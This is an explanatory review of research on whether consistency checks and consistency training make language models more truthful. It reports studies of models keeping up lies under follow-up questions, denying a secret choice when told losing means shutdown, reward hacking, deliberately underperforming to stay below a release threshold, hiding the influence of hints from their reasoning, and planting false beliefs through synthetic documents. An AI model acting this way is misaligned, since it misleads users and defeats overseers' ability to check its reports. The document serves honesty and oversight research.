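KL(Q‖P) × √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ)))

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from *Q* with a code designed for *P*. It is zero when *Q* and *P* match. The limit is therefore highest for the model that best matches the source of the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice.

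They also explain that this proves little. The theorem applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the answers take 100 bits, δ has to be far smaller than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the theorem covers only extremely unlucky outcomes. A method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than others in ordinary cases, and the researchers haven't compared it with other forms of regularisation. They offer only a conjecture, with an informal argument, about when maximising coherence alone gives the same result as also fitting the known answers.

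Even if the theorem covered ordinary cases, it wouldn't show whether a pretrained model matches the truth or only what people write, including their misconceptions. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's knowledge already makes most "coherent-but-false" answers improbable. But they accept that the method may settle on a false set of answers if the model doesn't score the true answers as more coherent than a typical set.

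### Experiments on coherence

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, as well as solutions meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters then judged them. When it scored solutions one by one, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. The researchers also measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the model read them together:

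log P(all the solutions together) − sum of log P(each solution alone)

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which makes it fit badly with related work. The result directly supports the argument about linked questions, but GPT-5 had no reason to make its false solutions agree with each other. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not extend to deception that arises naturally or through training.

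In another experiment, a billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying it required the answer key. On problems not used in the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

Coherence can also spread a quality unrelated to truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually called it "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this as a slightly cherry-picked case. Still, it shows that the most common style of answering doesn't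 always prevail.

### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods under less favourable conditions. The methods included CCS, PCA and the repeated relabelling described above, which they call bootstrapping. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested "easy-to-hard" training, in which a probe learns from simple statements with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger.

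One challenge was a distracting feature more salient than truth. For the mathematics tests in the table, the researchers added the feature to one of two solutions at random, so it did not indicate which was right. In the other two tests, the prompt specified what to label, but the data also contained a competing feature.

| Material | What the labels should follow | Distracting feature | Result |
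|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correctness | A professor agrees with one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Mathematics | Correctness | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Mathematics | Correctness | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements | Factual correctness | Left or right leaning | All followed the leaning more closely, except groups of PCA probes |
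| News comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All followed toxicity about as closely or more so, except bootstrapping |

The methods could label political leaning well when the prompt asked for it, but most of them still labelled political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. Telling a model which concept to use may therefore not be enough to make the model use it.

Another challenge was unbalanced data, since a developer looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to train on. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a random harmless sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use those examples. That method scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but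 only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that performance was already poor with balanced data, partly because the methods picked up on distracting features such as length.

Imbalance did less harm in mathematics. CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when every solution was right.

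The third challenge was questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions and wanted confident labels only for the mathematics. They measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from the mathematics. This share approaches 100% when a method gives all the opinions a neutral score, and is 50% when the method treats the two kinds of material alike. No method that worked without correct labels for this material reached 60%, though some were good at ranking the mathematics solutions. Bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct.

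The researchers also tried combining many probes, and training on easy questions with known answers alongside the consistency loss. These changes helped in some tests, but no method was reliable across all three challenges.

### Could raters' beliefs fit together best?

Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth, but none of their tests measures this directly. The professor test comes closest, since one sentence about what an expert thought misled most methods. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that simple methods may fail where people's beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

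The evidence is mixed. ICM did far better than people at guessing authors' gender, and it separated truth from misconceptions well, even if the answer key helped. But people may have no firm shared beliefs about how men and women write blogs, which would have left the method little to copy. Finding true answers would be harder where most raters share a detailed false view.

A simple calculation shows the effect coherence can have in that case. Suppose raters are wrong about 10 of 100 linked questions. The model assigns a 40% probability to the explanation that the labels record the truth and 60% to the explanation that they record what raters believe. Under either explanation, each label has a 5% chance of being recorded wrongly by accident.

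A labelling that follows the truth on five of the disputed questions and the raters on the other five is about a million times less probable than one that follows either on all ten. So the search for coherence almost certainly rejects a mixture. But the raters' version is 1.5 times as probable as the truth, because 60% is 1.5 times 40%. Adding more questions makes mixtures even less probable but leaves that ratio unchanged.

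One reliable answer to a disputed question would reverse the result. If the developer tests the bridge and fixes that label, it counts as a slip under the raters' version, which makes the truth about 13 times as probable. Fixing the label of any of the 90 undisputed questions would make no difference, because both versions already give the same answer.

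## Does training a model to be consistent make it more truthful?

Internal coherence maximization uses consistency to choose training labels. Developers can also directly reward a model for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question, giving the same answer whoever asks, or giving answers to different questions that fit together. The argument about linked questions concerns the third kind of consistency, but much of the recent work rewards agreement on a single question.

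### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and the method treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

With this reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of 500 problems. On the broader set, it did almost as well as when trained on the right answers. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

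Training a model on its own votes can make it more accurate when its mistakes are scattered. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on each of two questions. On the first, it gives two different wrong answers 30% of the time each, so training raises its accuracy to 100%. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, so training lowers its accuracy to zero. Its average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, even though it now gives that wrong answer every time.

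Zuo and colleagues found that the reward can be accurate even when the majority is wrong. At the start of training on the AIME problems, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the bridge's load limit. It answers 80 tonnes twice, the correct 65 once, and seven other numbers once each. The most common answer is 80, so only 80 is rewarded. The seven other wrong answers get no reward, as they should, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But the only rewarded answer is false, so a high share of correct rewards can be misleading.

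Sampling more answers and taking the majority fixes only some of a model's errors. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 65 attempts about 95%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five attempts and about 5% with 65. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors due to chance variation in the sample from those due to a bias in the model's typical answer. They conclude that developers generally can't detect the bias without outside supervision, so the paper's method deals only with chance variation.

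### How the training collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this kind of training for longer. Early on, the same Qwen model improved about as fast as a copy trained on the right answers, and at its best it was roughly twice as accurate as before training. On the hardest of three training sets, its accuracy on new problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as its reward suddenly rose. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

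That strategy earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always match the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a small model answered "0" to a problem about dissolving sugar and to another about a spinning wheel, although its written reasoning had reached the right answer to both. It earned full reward because all its attempts at each problem gave "0".

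A check on linked questions could catch this particular failure, because an answer that the solution needs 0 grams of sugar contradicts the question's statement that it contains sugar. The majority reward does not test for such contradictions.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- Developers can stop training when accuracy starts to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the training set was enough.
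- They can take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model can't change its own target.
- They can train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they can identify without an answer key by how often the model's attempts agree.

Training was also stable with only 30 problems. The model settled on an answer to each one, and the reward then provided no further training signal.

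More recent methods try to avoid rewarding popular mistakes. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer gains votes with each round. Unlike the other two, its method adds information from outside the model, by using tools to check the answers.

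Researchers still disagree about when training without labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that some of the gains come from test questions already in a model's training data, or appear even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Consistency may therefore explain less of the early improvements than it seems to.

### The same answer whoever asks

Consistency training can also target a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, reduce it in three steps:

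1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without revealing the asker's opinion, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", choosing the suggested option at random.
3. Train the model to respond to the question with the hint as it did to the question without it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo chose a particular wrong answer more often when a hint pointed to it. On new tasks, consistency training reduced this increase from 23 percentage points to 3, while training the model on its own answers without any hints reduced it only to 16. Consistency training also weakened eight other influences that it hadn't targeted, such as a misleading pattern in the examples, from an average of 43 points to 27.

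The training also reduced a kind of falsehood that raters find hard to catch. In a sample of responses to exam questions, the share that gave coherent but biased reasoning for a wrong answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. But accuracy on questions without hints didn't improve, going from 62.9% before training to 61.5% afterwards. The model also didn't become more consistent when the researchers reworded a question.

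*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to newer models from Google. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested on the MMLU exam, and its accuracy on that exam without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided the suggestion, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
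| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

All five models became less sycophantic, while their accuracy without suggestions changed by less than two percentage points. This is the expected result, because the method makes a model more truthful when it would have answered correctly without the user's suggestion, but doesn't correct answers that would have been wrong anyway.

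Consistency training can even remove a true answer. Suppose a model tells an anonymous user that a bridge can bear 85 tonnes, agrees with a haulier who suggests 90, and agrees with an engineer who suggests the correct figure, 65. If the training target is 85 in all three cases, the trained model will answer consistently but will no longer give the engineer the correct figure.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found this effect in two small models. They took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, then added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training by any of four methods, they followed both kinds far less often. The right hints lost about as much influence as the wrong ones, so the models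 had learned to ignore hints rather than judge whether they were right.

What the models learned also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints.

### Training a model that is already sycophantic

This kind of training teaches the model to respond as it does when prompts contain no hints, so it depends on those responses being good. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they used only prompts that the model had handled safely before they added anything to them.

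Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already behaved badly. They first trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, which led the models to confirm wrong answers too. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, and only a quarter of the 174 runs reduced sycophancy. One kind, which matches the model's internal activity with and without the hint, raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Chua and colleagues' method raised it by 10 points, but its results varied too much between runs to rule out chance.

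The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. The models hacked rewards in many different ways, but their sycophantic answers nearly always followed the same pattern of agreement and praise. If this is right, consistency training would be least effective against a false account that a model gives on every attempt.

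Sycophancy rose sharply in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but hardly changed on average in versions that developers had already trained to act as assistants. The researchers also created the sycophancy artificially, so the result shows that the risk exists, but not how often it occurs in practice.

Training can also hide the influence of a hint without removing it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after training with Chua and colleagues' method, two models were less likely to mention a hint in their responses when it still changed their answers. This makes sense, because the training examples were responses to questions without a hint, so they never mentioned one.

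Imran and colleagues propose rewarding only the final choice. Let *p* be how often the model picks the suggested answer when it sees the hint, and *q* how often it picks that answer without the hint. Each attempt with the hint earns:

−(p − q) × (T − p)

where *T* is 1 if the attempt picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If *p* is 40% and *q* is 5%, following the hint earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. The reward ignores the explanation, so the model can still say that it noticed the hint. Against types of hint not used in training, this worked at least as well as the older method, and the models mostly kept mentioning the hints.

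Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar problem in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Training on what a claim implies

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, come closer to the argument about linked questions. Their method trains a model on sets of related statements:

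1. The model writes a statement, called the seed.
2. It writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true, judging each one separately.
4. A program finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without breaking any of the links.
5. The model trains on the result.

Suppose the seed is "the bridge can bear 80 tonnes" and the model gives it a 60% chance of being true. The model gives a 30% chance to "the bridge can bear 70 tonnes", which follows from the seed, and a 70% chance to "the limit is 65 tonnes", which contradicts it. If the seed is labelled true, the only consistent labels have a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 5%. If it is labelled false, the most probable consistent labels have a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20%. The method therefore labels the seed false, even though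 the model rated it as probably true on its own.

But if the model is confident in the whole false account, the method keeps it. With probabilities of 90%, 90% and 20%, the labels that make the seed true score 65%, and the best alternative scores 7%.

The full method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that enforces the links between statements, accuracy rose only to 77.5%. But training the model on its own seed statements alone, with no linked statements, gave 80.0%, which wasn't significantly worse than the full method, so these results are not strong evidence that consistency improves accuracy.

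A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Exactly one claim in each pair was true. The "both false" column below follows from the published figures.

| Training | Called both true | Called both false | Both right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
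| With contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Training on contradictions made the model much less likely to call both claims in a contradictory pair true, but it didn't improve accuracy more than training on the seeds alone did. Instead, the model mostly made the opposite mistake of calling both claims false. Correcting forecasts by arbitrage had a similar result.

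Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method raises accuracy on a question if the model's answers to related seed questions are right often enough and seeing a right one helps enough with the question. Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of answering the question correctly. If 80% of the seed answers are right, seeing a right one has to raise that chance to at least 62.5%. If only half are right, it has to raise it to 100%. The simplified version leaves out the consistency step, so the proof doesn't show that consistency itself helps.

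The method can also start from a statement that somebody supplies and marks as true. The researchers tested this with invented facts and questions whose answers depended on them. After ordinary training on ten invented facts alone, the model gave the answers they implied 0.7% of the time. One version of deductive closure training raised this to 41.7%. The method is useful for updating a model when the world changes, but the result shows that it spreads the consequences of a false claim as readily as those of a true one. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to train models on consistent false facts.

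Later methods extend the majority reward by linking questions to each other. One of these, Co-Rewarding, is described in the survey mentioned above. It rewards agreement across questions with related meanings and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. The slower copy makes it harder for the model to change its own target, but the model and the copy get their answers from the same source.

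### Christiano's plausibility experiment

None of these experiments directly tests whether consistency makes a model honest about subjects that its raters can't check. In 2021 Christiano proposed one that would. Researchers would take a model that has learned to predict both English and French text, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The raters would have a dictionary and a grammar book, so they could check answers about definitions and grammar, but not tone. The model would train on correct answers about definitions and grammar. For tone, raters would reward only answers that sound plausible. Bilingual speakers would then check whether the answers about tone are true.

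A plausible answer must at least address the question, so a model asked whether the writer is angry or sad can't respond with the definition of a French word. Christiano suggested adding consistency checks, such as comparing the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning, or asking about the same phrase in several contexts. The model would then have to give either true answers or convincing false ones. Since it already has to answer truthfully about grammar and definitions, doing the same for tone might be the easiest policy to learn.

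Christiano thought the experiment would probably fail without the plausibility training and was much more likely to work with it, but he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%. One reader was more pessimistic and expected the answers to become much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate. In that case, the training could hide the problem by removing the mistakes raters would have noticed.

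Nobody seems to have run the experiment in this form. In the tests described earlier, Canavan and colleagues combined a consistency loss with easy questions whose answers were known, but they trained probes to read a model's internal activity rather than training the model to answer. Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on 20 claims from a trusted source together with statements it had generated itself. The model reached 84.9% accuracy, but the trusted claims were of the same kind as the test claims, so the experiment didn't test whether honesty carries over to a subject that nobody has checked.

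Even a positive result with French would leave some doubt, because the model could have learned to imitate the many honest explanations of French sentences on the internet without learning to report its own knowledge. Christiano therefore suggested repeating the experiment with games. A model that has learned to play StarCraft without reading anything about it would have no explanations to imitate, and expert players could still check what it said.

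## Can AI models keep a false story straight under follow-up questions?

The argument about linked questions assumes that false answers are hard to keep consistent with each other. Researchers can test this directly by getting a person or a model to give a false answer and then asking follow-up questions about it.

### Interviews with human suspects

Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) reviewed 20 studies in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* and found that groups of liars were often as consistent as groups telling the truth, and sometimes more so. Liars tend to agree on a simple story beforehand and repeat it. People telling the truth rarely prepare, and they reconstruct the event from memory each time, so details drop out and new ones appear. Many police officers and members of the public treat contradictions as a sign of lying, but observers who judged adults by their consistency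 were right only 52.5% to 70% of the time.

Preparation helps much less when questions are unexpected. In one experiment that Vernham and colleagues describe, interviewers questioned the two members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed as well as honest pairs on questions they could anticipate, but less well on unexpected ones, such as where things were. Daniel's question about the tree was of this kind.

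*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) combined several ways of making a lie harder to maintain. Guilty participants committed a mock crime, while innocent ones did harmless tasks. The guilty could then ask the experimenter about those tasks before everyone tried to convince an interviewer that they had done them. The interviewer asked for specific details, such as the colour of an office door, and wanted quick answers. A week later, without warning, the participants had to answer the same questions again.

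Contradictions between the two interviews were enough to classify about 70% of participants correctly. The figure was about 85% for evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", and over 90% for a measure that combined the two. The interviewers' own judgements were right only 54% of the time. Someone cross-checking an AI model might therefore learn more from evasive answers than from contradictions, especially if training has already penalised contradictions.

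The kind of inconsistency matters too. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes a study by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Of the details they gave both times, 95% were accurate, compared with 93% of those they left out the second time and 87% of those they added, but only 49% of those that contradicted the earlier account. A consistency check that penalised every difference between two accounts would mostly penalise accurate details.

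These methods are far from reliable in practice. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) found in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* that unexpected questions did not raise interviewers' accuracy above chance. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* concludes that the evidence for every method of analysing people's statements is sparse at best. It adds that experiments may exaggerate success, because participants who judge many statements in a row learn what the lies in that set are like.

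Within a single conversation, a model has an advantage over a human suspect because it can reread everything it has said, while a person who invents the colour of a door may forget it within a week. The model is at a disadvantage across separate conversations, where it usually can't see the invented detail at all. Its answers will then match only if the copies of the model in both conversations would invent the same detail, or if both can predict what the questioner already believes.

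### Follow-up questions in the same conversation

Early language models already stuck to their lies when challenged. According to *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in response to more than 80% of follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?" and "Are you lying?". But a model can answer these questions by repeating itself, without working out what else would have to be true if the lie were true.

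In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told models to deceive consistently and asked them 600 trivia, translation and mathematics questions. An answer counted as deceptive if it was false and the model normally got that question right. After each deceptive answer, the researchers gave the model an unrelated task and then asked a follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up reworded the original question. For mathematics and translation, it built on the false answer, so the model couldn't stay consistent just by repeating that answer.

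The researchers gave most models the instruction in two forms, and the table shows one form for each model. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions it could answer | Deceptive first answers | Deceptive again at the follow-up | Consistent with the first answer | Share of first deceptions kept up consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 543 | 383 (71%) | 349 (91%) | 263 (75%) | 69% |
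| GPT-4o | 583 | 309 (53%) | 226 (73%) | 198 (88%) | 64% |
| o1-preview | 571 | 178 (31%) | 83 (47%) | 50 (60%) | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 553 | 543 (98%) | 46 (8%) | 24 (52%) | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 580 | 463 (80%) | 34 (7%) | 16 (47%) | 3% |

Llama and Gemini deceived readily at first but rarely did so again when asked follow-up questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o kept up a consistent falsehood about two-thirds of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't in the table because it either refused or said that its answer was false. All of these models are now well out of date.

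Each falsehood was tested with only one follow-up question. If o1 had an independent 69% chance of staying consistent on each question, it would keep its story straight through five follow-ups about 15% of the time and through ten about 2% of the time. The real figures would probably be higher, because lies that hold up under one question are likely to be easier to maintain.

The results fit the premise that false answers are hard to coordinate, but they don't measure how much harder this is than coordinating truthful ones, because Vaugrante and colleagues give no consistency rate for truthful answers to similar follow-ups. They suggest that models often failed because they had to remember the instruction to deceive while building on their earlier answer. A model that had learned in training to please raters would have no such instruction to remember.

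### Different questions for copies of one conversation

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a way closer to Daniel's. A model secretly chooses an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must stick to its choice. It answers general questions that fit every remaining object. The researchers then copy the whole conversation once for each object. In one copy the model must say whether the object is the apple, in another whether it is the banana, and so on.

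An honest model says yes in exactly one copy of the conversation. If every copy says no, the answers contradict each other, although each looks normal on its own. The researchers have to ask about all four objects, because an honest model that had chosen the fourth would say no to the other three.

Each model played 300 games under each of three conditions. With no incentive to lie, no model denied every object. Telling the models that they would lose if they said yes to the right object made almost no difference. When the researchers added that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, and GPT-4o in none.

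So separate questioning can expose lies that no single conversation would reveal. But in this game, no consistent lie would have helped the models. If the real choice was the apple, all the copies could have pretended it was the banana, but then the copy asked about the banana would have lost. A model that tries to please raters can often do better by giving every rater the account that most of them already believe.

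The test also counts a model that changed its choice from copy to copy, which breaks the rules but is not quite the same as lying about a choice it had kept.

### False beliefs that survive questioning

A false story should be easier to maintain if the model believes it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) tested this by training models on false facts, such as the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true. They then had a language model write 40,000 documents that fitted the description, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained another model on them.

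They then checked whether the model used the false fact when the question didn't mention it. For the cake example, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second AI spent four rounds of conversation pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused.

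Models mostly maintained plausible falsehoods despite all of this. Longer reasoning made little difference, even though the researchers told the model to look for contradictions with other things it knew. Models changed position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Falsehoods that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated it. Linked questions could expose such a falsehood, because the model still has a lot of knowledge that conflicts with it.

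Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on simple questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. This supports the idea that a falsehood is harder to defend when the model doesn't believe it. However, the two instructions conflicted, and the model may just have followed the second. A model trained to maintain a falsehood would not depend on an instruction that a questioner could override.

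The false facts were consistent mostly because the training documents all followed one description. Producing the documents cost about $80 per fact. The model then had a ready-made account to draw on when it answered. A widespread misconception may need no such preparation, because people have already written many documents that agree about it.

A model can also learn to build on false facts it wasn't trained on. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact. They then gave it new false facts in its prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on a new fact without attributing it to the prompt 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

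This model did nearly as well on many questions about a fact's consequences as models trained on that particular fact. In one example, it made up supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. It abandoned the false story more often when users pushed back, and it did less well on false facts from other collections. Still, once a model has learned this skill, each new falsehood may take only a sentence to set up, which weakens the premise that coordinating false answers takes a lot of effort.

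Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the models' internal activity. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" showed up there. In the trained model, these words were no more common for false facts than for true ones. This makes it less likely that the trained model was only pretending to believe the false facts, but a monitor looking for such words would also have missed them.

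### Does greater capability favour the truth?

*The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models contradict themselves less when they have no reason to lie. It asked each model about a claim three times in neutral terms, and added two questions about related details for yes-or-no claims. A truthful policy should therefore pass consistency checks more easily as models improve.

The researchers also put the models in situations that encouraged lying, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Many of the lies did not last once the pressure was gone. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of the original situation and asked whether its earlier answer had been true, its reply matched the benchmark's assessment 84% of the time.

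Greater capability also seems to help models maintain false accounts. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the resulting beliefs were at least as firm in the larger models as in the smaller ones. In Vaugrante and colleagues' test, o1 was much better at maintaining a falsehood than its predecessor, o1-preview. But GPT-4o scored 64% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3%, although they came out within months of each other. How developers train a model may therefore matter as much as how capable it is.

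A consistency check depends on how much more consistent truthful models are than deceptive ones. Suppose a truthful model is consistent on 95% of follow-ups and a deceptive one on 69%, as o1 was. If a model passes five independent follow-ups, the odds that it is truthful rise about fivefold. If better models raise the two figures to 99.5% and 98%, the same increase takes about 105 follow-ups. An AI grader could easily ask that many, so even a small gap is useful, but more questions won't help if the gap closes completely.

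### Training models to confess

OpenAI's confessions, reports rewarded only for honesty, use a single follow-up request instead of many. The model must list the instructions and standards its main answer should have met, state whether it met them, and describe any uncertainties or judgement calls. It keeps the reward for its main answer even if it admits to cheating. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line through which the model can turn itself in.

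The judge doesn't need a list of right answers, so OpenAI can train models to confess on ordinary tasks as well as on honesty tests. Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after this training, using kinds of misbehaviour that the training hadn't covered. When the model had misbehaved, training made it significantly more likely to say so and to name the instruction it had broken. Before training, it had more often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

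Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline, but the cases matter to the argument because a judge can check whether an answer is wrong much more easily than why the model gave it.

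Critics have asked whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. The tests tempted it to misbehave in its main answer, but not necessarily to lie about the misbehaviour afterwards. The OpenAI team examined the model's confessions from before training and found none that deliberately left out a fault, so there may have been little lying to correct.

The word-counting experiment described earlier is better evidence, because the model learned to fool the judge in its main answers while its confessions became more accurate. But the team did not train a comparison model without confessions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

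### Faults the judge would miss

Barak and colleagues call honesty the "path of least resistance", because a model that has cheated can simply admit it and point to the evidence. The main objection is that honesty stops being the easiest path when the judge can't recognise the fault even after the model explains it, or would never find it without help. After a theft that left no visible trace in the SmartVault, a model could report that nothing went wrong, and checking that report would be as hard as checking the vault.

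One critic illustrated the problem with rough numbers. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the judge will notice subtle tampering that the model doesn't mention, and a 5% chance that it will misunderstand an honest explanation and mark it as inaccurate. If both outcomes carry the same penalty, the model's expected penalty is 50 times as high if it confesses as if it keeps quiet. The model would do better to admit a few minor faults and leave out the tampering.

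The critic suggested a bonus for the most serious fault that the model accurately confesses. If the penalty is 1 point, a bonus of just over 0.05 points makes confessing worthwhile when the judge understands the explanation 95% of the time, but the bonus has to be about 4 points when the judge understands only 20% of the time. A bonus that large could encourage the model to commit serious faults in order to confess them, unless developers keep the bonus from affecting how the model learns to write its main answers.

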